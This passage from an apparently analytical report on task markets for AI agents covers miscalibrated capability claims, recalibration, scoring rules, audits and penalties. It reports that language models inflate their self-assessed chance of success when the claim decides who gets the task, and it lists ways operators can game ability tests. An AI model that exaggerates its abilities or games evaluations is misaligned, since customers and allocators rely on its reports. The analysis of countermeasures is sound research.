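Suppose that all the agents are equally able and that their claims contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a score with no upper limit. The highest claim is then too high by an average of 0.15 among 10 agents, 0.25 among 100 and 0.32 among 1,000. Claims are correct on average, but the allocator picks the agent with the largest overestimate, which tends to be larger when there are more agents.

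If all the agents are equally able, the customer is disappointed but gets the same quality of work as before. The damage is greater when weaker agents also judge themselves less accurately, as the small models in Suvarna and colleagues' experiment did. Suppose nine out of ten agents have a true score of 0.8 and estimate it with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the rest have a true score of 0.6 and estimate it with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each agent's errors average zero.

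| Number of agents | Chance that a weaker agent makes the highest claim |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 97% |

These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because a probability of success can't exceed 1. Extreme claims would cluster near the top of the scale, as Gemini's did at 99 per cent, and the allocator would have to break ties.

Agents built on the same model probably share much of its error. If 1,000 agents run on six models and all copies of a model make the same error, the highest claim is too high by only about 0.13. But every copy of the most overconfident model then outranks every other agent, and those copies could receive most of the tasks.

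A large market can also cancel errors out, if they vary from task to task. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, studied markets with many colleges that would all agree on how good each student is, except that each college has only its own noisy estimate. A student needs just one college to rate them highly, so their highest estimate is the one that matters. If the errors have a fixed limit, then as the number of colleges grows, every student's largest overestimate becomes about the same, and almost all the places go to the best students. If very large errors are common enough, the highest estimate depends on luck instead of ability, and every student ends up with the same chance of a place.

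That result requires each student's errors to be independent across colleges. Likewise, an agent that overrates itself on one task must be no more likely to overrate itself on another. MarketBench suggests that agents' errors are not independent, since the models' average self-assessments over the same 93 tasks ranged from 12 points too high to 17 points too low. Adding more tasks does not cancel an error that an agent repeats on all of them.

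### How much does recalibration help?

If a model's errors persist, an allocator can use that model's record to correct its claims.

Fradkin and Krishnan gave this information to the models themselves, telling each model before every forecast its pass rate on the other tasks and how far off its earlier forecasts had been. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7 to 80.6 per cent, close to the actual pass rate of 79 per cent. Calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.107 to 0.062. But the average auction profit barely changed, from 8.5 to 8.2 cents a task. The models estimated their overall success rate more accurately but were still poor at predicting which tasks they would succeed at.

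Calibration alone doesn't make a claim useful. A model that passes 80 per cent of tasks and predicts an 80 per cent chance of success on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its claims can't be used to identify which tasks suit it. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a statistical correction reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews from 0.42 to 0.01. The correction could not improve the model's ability to tell successes from failures, which was only slightly better than chance.

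Recalibration helps more when the models have different strengths. In *Agora*, Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) tested recalibration in an auction where two models compete for each step of a problem, mainly on their stated confidence. They used public benchmarks with known answers to measure the gap between each model's confidence and its accuracy on different kinds of task, then corrected its bids to match. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for SPIQA, of answers above a quality threshold.

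| Benchmark | One model does everything | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions about papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

With raw confidence, the auction did worse on four of the five benchmarks than giving all the work to one model, but with corrected confidence it did better on all five. The gain was largest on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding the relevant material and the other at reasoning about it. Some of the other gains are less certain. AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer is worth 3.3 points, and 1.2 points of the MMLU-Pro score came from feedback based on the correct answers, which an allocator would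 often lack.

The auction barely beat the single model on SciCode, probably because the researchers had developed the correction on competitive programming rather than scientific code. A correction learned on one kind of task can be wrong for another. For example, an allocator might learn from MarketBench to raise Claude Opus 4.5's claims by four points. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, where the model greatly overestimated itself, that correction would have made the overestimates slightly worse.

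### Misjudged capacity

Agents can also misjudge how much work they can take on. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 predict how long they would take to finish tasks such as coding and research, and most of the predictions were too long. If a forecast is twice the true time, an operator that divides its available hours by that forecast will report half its real capacity and leave agents idle.

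The MarketBench models made the opposite error about cost. Operators pay for a model by the token, a unit of text. Gemini's forecast was about 1,800 tokens per task, but it used about 56,000. An operator relying on such a forecast could accept far more work than its budget would cover. DA fills whatever number of places an agent reports, so it would not correct either error.

### Why mistaken rankings do less harm

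Agents may also make mistakes when they rank tasks, but these do much less harm in a large market. *Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2022) brings together three studies of university admissions in Hungary, Australia and Israel. In each, some applicants ranked a programme without a scholarship above the identical programme with one, or left out the version with the scholarship. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the applicants who could make this mistake did so. But correcting it would have changed the result for at most 20 per cent of those who made it, and for fewer than 10 per cent in two of the studies.

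Most of these mistakes concerned places the applicant could not have got anyway. Suppose an agent prefers task 1 to task 2, then task 3, then task 4, and its score is below the cutoff for task 1 but above the cutoffs for the others. An honest list gets it task 2. So does any other list that puts task 2 above tasks 3 and 4, including one that leaves out task 1 or puts it last. Of the 65 lists the agent could submit, 21 get it task 2.

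Artemov and colleagues call a pattern of behaviour a "robust equilibrium" if every applicant gets within any chosen small amount of their best possible payoff once the market is large enough. They prove that almost all applicants may submit false lists in such an equilibrium, but that as the market grows, the share who get the place they would get if everyone were honest approaches 100 per cent.

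These results apply to applicant-proposing DA with one place per applicant. They require that the number of colleges stays fixed while applicants and places increase, that every combination of tastes and scores is possible, and that each applicant has at least a small chance of submitting an honest list. For AI agents, this would mean a fixed number of task types, many tasks of each type, and one task per agent.

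The results assume that colleges rank applicants by their actual scores, so they don't extend to errors in capability scores. If an agent leaves out a task it has no chance of getting, the assignment stays the same, but a wrong score can give the agent a chance at that task. Artemov and colleagues also use the scores to define which matchings are stable. If the scores are wrong, DA can produce a matching that is stable according to those scores but gives tasks to the wrong agents.

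A robust equilibrium also allows only mistakes that do little harm to the agents that make them. That limit doesn't protect the customer, who bears much of the loss when an agent overrates itself.

To estimate the size of that loss, suppose the agents in the earlier example with n agents and n/2 identical tasks report honestly, but their scores contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. In a large market, about 8 per cent of the tasks then go to agents from the worse half, and the mean true score of the agents with tasks falls from 0.75 to 0.74. The loss is small, but unlike the effect of mistaken rankings in a robust equilibrium, it does not shrink as the market grows.

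Misjudged ability can also lead an agent to rank tasks in an order that lowers its profit. Suppose task x pays 20 for success and task y pays 10, and an attempt at either costs 2. An agent believes it has a 90 per cent chance at both, so it expects a profit of 16 from x and 7 from y, and ranks x first. If its true chance at x is 30 per cent, its expected profit from x is only 4, which is 3 less than from y. The agent loses this 3 by ranking x first, however large the market is, so the mistake is too large to be consistent with a robust equilibrium.

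## What would make capability reports reliable?

An allocator that can't trust capability reports has four main options. It can measure ability directly, pay for accurate claims, pay for results, or check claims and punish false ones.

| Remedy | What the allocator must observe | What it must be able to charge or withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Measure ability | Test results or past results for each type of task | Nothing |
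| Pay for accurate claims | The results of a random sample of attempts, and what being chosen is worth to each agent | A charge equal to the benefit of being chosen |
| Pay for results | Whether the chosen agent succeeded | Usually a fee or a fine, as well as the payment |
| Check claims | The truth of the claims it checks | The task itself, or a deposit |

Measuring an agent's capabilities corrects honest mistakes as well as lies. Payments and penalties only give operators a reason to report what they believe, or to find out more before they report.

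### Measuring ability instead of asking

Suppose the allocator tests every agent on each type of task, ranks the agents by their results and runs agent-proposing DA. The rankings then don't depend on anything the agents submit, so once again an agent that takes only one task has no reason to submit a false preference list. If it can rank tasks freely, it also has no reason to underperform on the tests. Agents that take several tasks still have only the weaker large-market assurances.

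A short test can rank agents in the wrong order. If two agents have true success rates of 80 and 70 per cent, the allocator needs to give each about 100 test tasks to rank them correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the rates are 80 and 75 per cent, each agent needs about 375.

Operators can also raise an agent's score without improving its work:

- An operator can train its agent on the test tasks if they are public or if the allocator reuses them.
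- It can enter the same agent under several names and keep the best result. On a 50-task test, an agent with a true success rate of 60 per cent scores about 71 per cent on its best of ten entries.
- It can pass the test with an expensive version of the agent and then do the work with a cheaper one.

Fresh test tasks prevent the first trick, and a limit on entries per owner prevents the second. To detect a switch to a cheaper version, the allocator has to keep comparing an agent's results at work with its test score.

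Using an agent's track record avoids the need for separate tests, but it lets the agent's preference report on one day affect its ranking the next. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95 per cent of easy tasks and 60 per cent of hard ones. If the allocator ranks agents by their overall success rate, the agent may put easy tasks first to build up its record, even if hard tasks pay more. DA is strategy-proof for this agent within each day, but not over many days. The allocator can reduce the problem by comparing agents only on similar tasks.

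### Paying for accurate claims

A proper scoring rule pays an agent according to its stated probability and what then happens, and it pays most on average when the agent states its true belief. The accuracy score in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues is one example. An agent that states a probability r but believes its chance of success is q expects a score of

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

Only the last term depends on what the agent says, and it is zero when r = q.

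As that experiment showed, the score alone doesn't keep agents honest when the claim also decides who gets the task. If the allocator multiplies the score by a weight η, an agent that inflates its claim by d loses ηd² on average. If the inflated claim wins it a benefit b, it gains overall whenever

b > ηd².

The table shows how much inflation still pays when b = 1.

| Weight of the score (η) | Inflation that still pays |
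|---|---|
| 1 | Any amount below 1 |
| 10 | Below 0.32 |
| 100 | Below 0.10 |
| 10,000 | Below 0.01 |

The allocator has to make the payments a hundred times larger to shrink the range where exaggeration is profitable to a tenth of its size. No finite increase completely removes the incentive to exaggerate, because an agent gets the whole benefit of crossing the cutoff at once, while the penalty for a small exaggeration is close to zero.

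The remaining inflation may do no harm if every agent has the same amount to gain. In the earlier example of n agents competing for n/2 identical tasks, with b = 1 and η = 100, the cutoff can settle at 0.6 instead of 0.5. Agents with true scores between 0.5 and 0.6 all claim 0.6, and the better half of the agents still gets the tasks.

A task can go to a weaker agent when that agent has more to gain from it. Suppose a task is worth 1 to an agent with a true score of 0.52 and 4 to an agent with a true score of 0.45. With η = 100, the better agent can claim up to 0.62 without a net loss, while the weaker one can claim up to 0.65 and so gets the task.

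### Removing the benefit of being chosen

Zhou and colleagues test two ways of correcting the score. Compensated scoring, from a 2011 paper by Boutilier, deducts for the benefit the agent gets from being chosen. Audited pivot scoring, their own proposal, also deducts for the place the agent takes from others. In both, the allocator checks each agent's result with probability a, and z is 1 if it checks and 0 if it doesn't.

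| Term in the payment | Compensated scoring | Audited pivot scoring | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| −G | Yes | Yes | Takes back the benefit G that the agent gets from its assignment |
| −P | No | Yes | Charges the agent for the value that other agents could have added without it, according to their claims |
| (z/a)xy | No | Yes | Credits the agent with its actual result, where x is the value of its place and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
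| (z/a)ηS | Yes | Yes | Pays the accuracy score S, with weight η |

The allocator divides by a, the share of results it checks, to make up for the results it doesn't check. If it checks one result in ten, it multiplies the payment for each checked result by ten, so the average payment stays the same.

Under compensated scoring, the benefit and the charge cancel out, leaving only the accuracy score, so honesty is the agent's best strategy. Audited pivot scoring adds a loss for taking a place from a better agent. Suppose there is one place with a value of 1, a rival claims 0.70, and η = 1. An agent that believes its own chance is 0.40 could get the place by claiming 0.71. Under compensated scoring, it would expect to lose 0.31², or about 0.10. Under audited pivot scoring, it would also be charged 0.70 for a place in which it expects to earn 0.40, so it would expect to lose about 0.40 in total.

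The difference matters most near the cutoff. If the agent's true belief is 0.69, claiming 0.71 lowers its expected payoff by 0.0004 under compensated scoring and by 0.0104 under audited pivot scoring. Under the pivot rule, an agent that makes small errors in calculating its payoff is therefore less likely to take someone else's place.

Zhou and colleagues tried both corrections on the models from their inflation experiment, which could again use the payoff calculator.

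| Payment rule | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Average gap between claim and belief | Queries with exactly the honest assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected score | 75.3% | 0.325 | 0% |
| Compensated scoring | 2.1% | 0.007 | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.8% | 0.014 | 85.5% |

Both corrections remove the benefit of being chosen, which accounts for most of the improvement. Compensated scoring, the simpler rule, did better on two of the three measures. The pivot rule did better in simulations where software chose the claims using slightly inaccurate payoff estimates. At the larger of two error levels, 11.2 per cent of claims changed the assignment under the pivot rule, compared with 18.6 per cent under compensated scoring.

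Both rules assume that the allocator knows exactly how much each agent benefits from being chosen. Zhou and colleagues proved that if any of this benefit is left over, some agents near the cutoff can gain by exaggerating. In a simulation where the allocator misjudged the benefit by 5 per cent, it reached the honest assignment for 46.5 per cent of queries under the pivot rule and about 15 per cent under compensated scoring. Both figures were 100 per cent when it used the correct benefit. The rules also assume that agents are indifferent to risk, care only about the current round and don't collude.

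The main assumption would be hard to meet in a DA market. In the experiment, the researchers set the benefit at 1 for every agent. In a market with outside operators, the benefit of each task depends on the operator's costs and other opportunities, which the allocator doesn't know. The allocator can't infer the benefit from a preference list either, because the list only ranks the tasks. And if the allocator did know the benefits and took them all back, every task would be worth the same to the agent, so the agent would have no preferences for DA to satisfy.

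Another obstacle is that the audits have to include agents that weren't chosen, because otherwise an agent's claim would affect whether it gets a score. This was easy in the web-search experiment, since every agent had found its material before the selection. But an agent that doesn't get a coding task hasn't written any code, so the allocator would have to run a trial attempt. If 1,000 agents each made claims about 1,000 tasks and the allocator checked a tenth of the claims, it would need 100,000 attempts, which would be enough to rank the agents by measured ability instead of by their claims.

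Checking fewer claims saves money but makes the payments erratic. When Zhou and colleagues lowered the audit rate to 10 per cent, the variance of the payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing in the web-search task and 30 times as high in a database-repair task. At that rate, the allocator checked none of the six agents in more than half of the rounds.

### When nobody knows the right answer

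Software can't check the results of some work, such as a legal summary or a design. The allocator might then ask other agents to judge it. For such cases, economists have developed peer prediction, which pays judges based on how their reports about the same item compare.

These payments usually require the allocator to know in advance how the judges' opinions are related. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that learns this over many rounds. It starts with payments large enough to keep the judges honest even if its estimates are poor, then lowers the payments as the estimates improve. The total extra cost of having to learn the relationship grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the average extra cost per round is about a tenth as large.

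Under this method, honesty is a judge's best strategy if the other judges are honest, which is a weaker guarantee than strategy-proofness. If all the judges run on the same model and share its blind spots, the payments reward them for honestly reporting the same mistake. An owner with several judges could also have them agree on what to say.

### Paying for results

In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) studied agents that know their own costs and chances of success while the allocator knows neither. In their mechanism, each agent reports both, and the task goes to the agent with the highest expected surplus, pV − c, where p is its reported chance of success, V is the value of the completed task and c is its reported cost. The winner receives V if it succeeds. Whether or not it succeeds, it pays a fee equal to the highest expected surplus among the other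 agents' reports.

In their example, the task is worth 210.

| | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 30 | 50% | 75 |
| Agent 2 | 100 | 100% | 110 |
| Agent 3 | 60 | 90% | 129 |

Agent 3 gets the task and pays a fee of 110. Before its costs, it gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 110 if it fails. Its expected profit is 0.9 × 210 − 110 − 60 = 19.

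If agent 1 claimed to be certain of success, its surplus would appear to be 180 and it would win. It would then pay a fee of 129 for a task with a true surplus of only 75, and lose 54 on average. An agent's claim determines whether it wins, but the other agents' claims set the fee. An agent therefore gains from winning only if its true surplus is higher than the fee, and an honest claim makes it win in exactly those cases.

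The allocator keeps 110 whether agent 3 succeeds or fails. If an operator overestimates its agent, the work may still go to the wrong agent, but the operator now bears the loss instead of the customer.

The winner needs to be able to afford the loss if it fails. Agent 3 gains 40 nine times out of ten and loses 170 the rest of the time. An operator with 100 such tasks would almost certainly make a profit if the failures were independent, but a small operator with one task might not take the risk. The failures may not be independent, since copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses.

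*Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2013; an online copy of their 2002 conference paper) explains why the mechanism needs negative payments. If attempts cost nothing and the winner can never lose money, every agent does best by claiming it is certain to succeed.

*Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) instead ties every agent's payment to the winner's result. In one example, each agent receives 0.4 if the task succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails. Without the 0.6 charge, each would receive 1 for success and neither receive nor pay anything for failure. An agent paid this way wants the best agent to do the work, even if that is a rival. But the allocator pays everyone, so with 1,000 agents it would make 1,000 payments for one task.

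Porter and colleagues' mechanism also works for several tasks if their combined value is the sum of their separate values. It can fail when the value of one task depends on whether another is completed. Suppose a customer values a program and its tests at 3 together and at nothing separately. Only one agent can write the program, and only another can write the tests. Each agent's cost is either 0 or 2, and only the agent knows which. To be sure of getting the work done when an agent's cost is 2, the customer must offer that agent at least 2. An agent whose cost is 0 could claim the same payment, so the customer has to pay at least 4 in total for work worth 3. Porter and colleagues proved that no mechanism for such tasks can simultaneously make honesty always optimal, assign the tasks efficiently, let honest agents break even on average and protect the allocator from an expected loss.

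The allocator can avoid that loss if it can verify each agent's costs after the work is done, though honesty is then optimal for an agent only if the others are honest too. Verification may be more practical for AI agents than for human contractors, because an allocator that hosts the agents on its own computers can measure how much computing each one used.

Paying for results also helps with the interdependent values that capability reports create. Economists had shown that, under some standard assumptions, no mechanism can always choose the efficient outcome when values are interdependent. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that an efficient mechanism exists if the allocator first decides who gets what and payments are made only after the participants see how much their own outcomes are worth.

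For AI agents, the customer could report the value of the finished work, and the allocator could base the agent's payment on that report. The customer's own payment must not depend on its report, or it would have a reason to complain about good work. The customer then has no reason to lie, but it also has no strong reason to be careful. A customer that owns a rival agent might still have a reason to lie.

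### Contracts without fines

An allocator that can't impose fees or fines can still choose to pay agents only when they succeed. Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, worked out the most profitable way to do this. In their model, a completed task is worth 1 to the allocator. Each agent privately knows its chance of success p and its cost c, and can choose not to try after getting the task. The allocator knows how likely each combination of p and c is, but not which one an agent has.

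With a single task, an agent's incentives depend only on the ratio c/p, which is the smallest payment for success that makes an attempt worthwhile. The allocator also cares about p itself, and this causes a conflict. Suppose an agent could be one of two types:

| | Chance of success | Cost | Smallest acceptable payment | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
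| Unreliable | 10% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The allocator would much rather give the task to the reliable type. But any payment high enough for the reliable type also attracts the unreliable one, which can claim to be reliable. Bollini and colleagues proved that any mechanism that makes honesty optimal must give an agent the task at least as often when its ratio is lower. Here the unreliable type has the lower ratio, so it must get the task at least as often as the reliable one. Paying only for success therefore can't screen out agents that are bad at a task but cheap to run.

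A small fine would solve the problem in this example. If the allocator paid 0.40 for success and charged 0.05 for failure, the reliable type would still expect a profit of about 0.06, while the unreliable type would expect a small loss.

Bollini and colleagues found the most profitable mechanism for assigning one task. It calculates each agent's profit, adjusted for the extra payments needed to keep other types of agent honest, and gives the task to the agent with the highest adjusted profit. If no agent's adjusted profit is positive, the task is left unassigned. In one version, honesty is optimal whatever the other agents report. If the winner succeeds, this version pays it the highest ratio it could have reported and still won.

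Private information can greatly reduce what the allocator earns in this model. With N agents and K possible types each, the allocator can always earn at least 1/(NK) of what it would earn if it knew every agent's type, but in some cases it can't earn more than 8/(NK) of that amount. With 1,000 agents and five types, this upper limit is 0.16 per cent. These cases show that adding competitors doesn't guarantee a better result, but Bollini and colleagues built them as extreme tests of the limits, so they don't show how much a typical market would lose.

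With two tasks, there may be no best mechanism. Bollini and colleagues give an example with two agents, each of which is probably a specialist that always succeeds at task 1 and can't do task 2, but has a small chance of being a weak generalist that succeeds at either task 10 per cent of the time. To stop a generalist from posing as a specialist, the allocator can offer any agent that admits to being a generalist a tiny chance of getting task 2, with a very large payment for success. A specialist gains nothing from this offer because it can't do task 2. If the chance is one in 10,000, the payment has to be about 1,500 times the value of the task. The allocator can always increase its profit by making the chance smaller and the payment larger, so no offer is the best one.

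This limitation matters less in practice because the whole scheme raises the allocator's profit by less than 1 per cent in the example. A greater limitation for a large market is that the paper's method finds a nearly optimal mechanism efficiently only when the number of agents is small and fixed.

### Checking claims

The simplest deterrent is to check some claims and penalise false ones. If the allocator checks a claim with probability a, and an agent caught lying loses F, honesty is at least as profitable as lying when

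aF ≥ g,

where g is the gain from an undetected lie. If a lie is worth 10 and the allocator checks one claim in ten, the penalty has to be at least 100.

When checks are unreliable, the penalty must be larger. Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of false claims but wrongly flags 5 per cent of true ones. Lying raises the chance of a penalty by 75 percentage points per check, so the penalty has to be about 133. Honest agents then lose about 0.67 per claim on average to wrongful penalties.

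An allocator that can't use money can still withhold the task. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies an allocator with one item that every agent wants. The allocator can first check an agent's true value, at a cost. In the best mechanism, the allocator chooses a favoured agent and a threshold. If every other agent's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, is below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the item without a check. Otherwise, the allocator checks the agent whose claimed value minus checking cost is highest, and gives that agent the item if the claim is true.

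Suppose true scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and a check costs 0.02. The favoured agent then gets the task unchecked only if all the others claim less than 0.2. With ten agents, this has about a one in two million chance, so the allocator almost always checks the highest claim, but it needs only one check per task however many agents compete.

The theorem assumes that a check reveals the truth, but checking an agent's success rate might take hundreds of trial tasks. Also, a weak agent gets nothing whether it lies or tells the truth. A small deposit, which the agent loses if a check proves its claim false, would give it a reason to be honest.

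The allocator might only learn whether an agent's report was true after the agent has done the work. *Optimal Allocation with Ex Post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies this case, assuming the penalty can take back only part of what the winner gained. If the allocator can take back 80 per cent, a successful liar keeps 20 per cent. To keep weak agents honest, the allocator must therefore give them at least a fifth of the strongest agents' chance of getting the task.

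With many agents, the best mechanism shortlists every agent above a threshold and a random fraction of those below it, then draws the winner by lot. If true scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the best threshold for an 80 per cent penalty is about 0.69. About 31 per cent of tasks then go to agents below the threshold, and the winner's average score is also about 0.69. Adding more agents doesn't raise this average, even though a market with 1,000 agents almost certainly contains one with a score above 0.99. The allocator can't identify the better agents without stronger penalties or earlier checks.

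### Who pays the penalty?

A language model has no money, so its operator pays any fine. This works well if the operator writes the capability reports or tells the model what to claim. If the model exaggerates without being told to, the fine still gives the operator a reason to correct the model's claims or use a different model. The fine changes the model's own behavior only if its training or instructions make it respond to penalties. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, rewards that were only numbers in a prompt still changed what the models claimed.

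A fine doesn't deter an operator that can't pay it or can return under another name. The allocator can ask for a deposit, but the deposit has to grow with the number of tasks. If a lie is worth 10 and the allocator checks one claim in ten, a deposit of 100 is enough for one task. An operator with 1,000 agents could lie about all of them at once and lose the deposit only once, so it would need to deposit 100,000. A deposit that large may keep out small operators with good agents.

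Excluding a dishonest operator is more effective than excluding the model it uses, because the operator can switch to another model and other operators may use the same model honestly.

### Adding money to deferred acceptance

If the allocator announces the payment terms for each task in advance and offers every agent the same terms, agents can take them into account when they rank the tasks. Agent-proposing DA is then still strategy-proof for agents that take one task, as long as their reports don't affect the tasks' rankings of agents. If the terms depend on an agent's capability report, the agent's ranking of tasks can depend on what it claims about its ability, and the standard theorem no longer applies.

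*Matching with Contracts* (Hatfield and Milgrom, 2005) extended deferred acceptance to proposals that include terms such as a wage. When each agent takes one task and each task needs one agent, the procedure still produces a stable match, and agents still can't gain by misreporting their preferences.

The allocator could combine DA with Porter and colleagues' mechanism by promising to pay an agent the full value of each task it completes successfully. Agents then propose the fees they would pay for the right to try. The allocator receives the fee whether or not the agent succeeds, so it can rank proposals by fee alone and doesn't need capability reports.

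In the example of the task worth 210, agents start by offering low fees and raise their offers when the task rejects them. Agent 1 drops out at 75 and agent 2 at 110, so agent 3 gets the task for about 110, the same fee as before. With several tasks, each agent proposes its favorite combination of task and fee among those that haven't yet rejected it. The result is stable, meaning that no agent and task could agree on a different fee that both would prefer.

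There seem to be no published tests of this combination with AI agents. It requires tasks with clear success criteria and separate values, and operators that can afford the fees. An owner with several agents can also exploit it. If agents 2 and 3 have the same owner, the owner can keep agent 2 out of the bidding. Agent 3 then gets the task for about 75 instead of 110, and the customer loses the difference.
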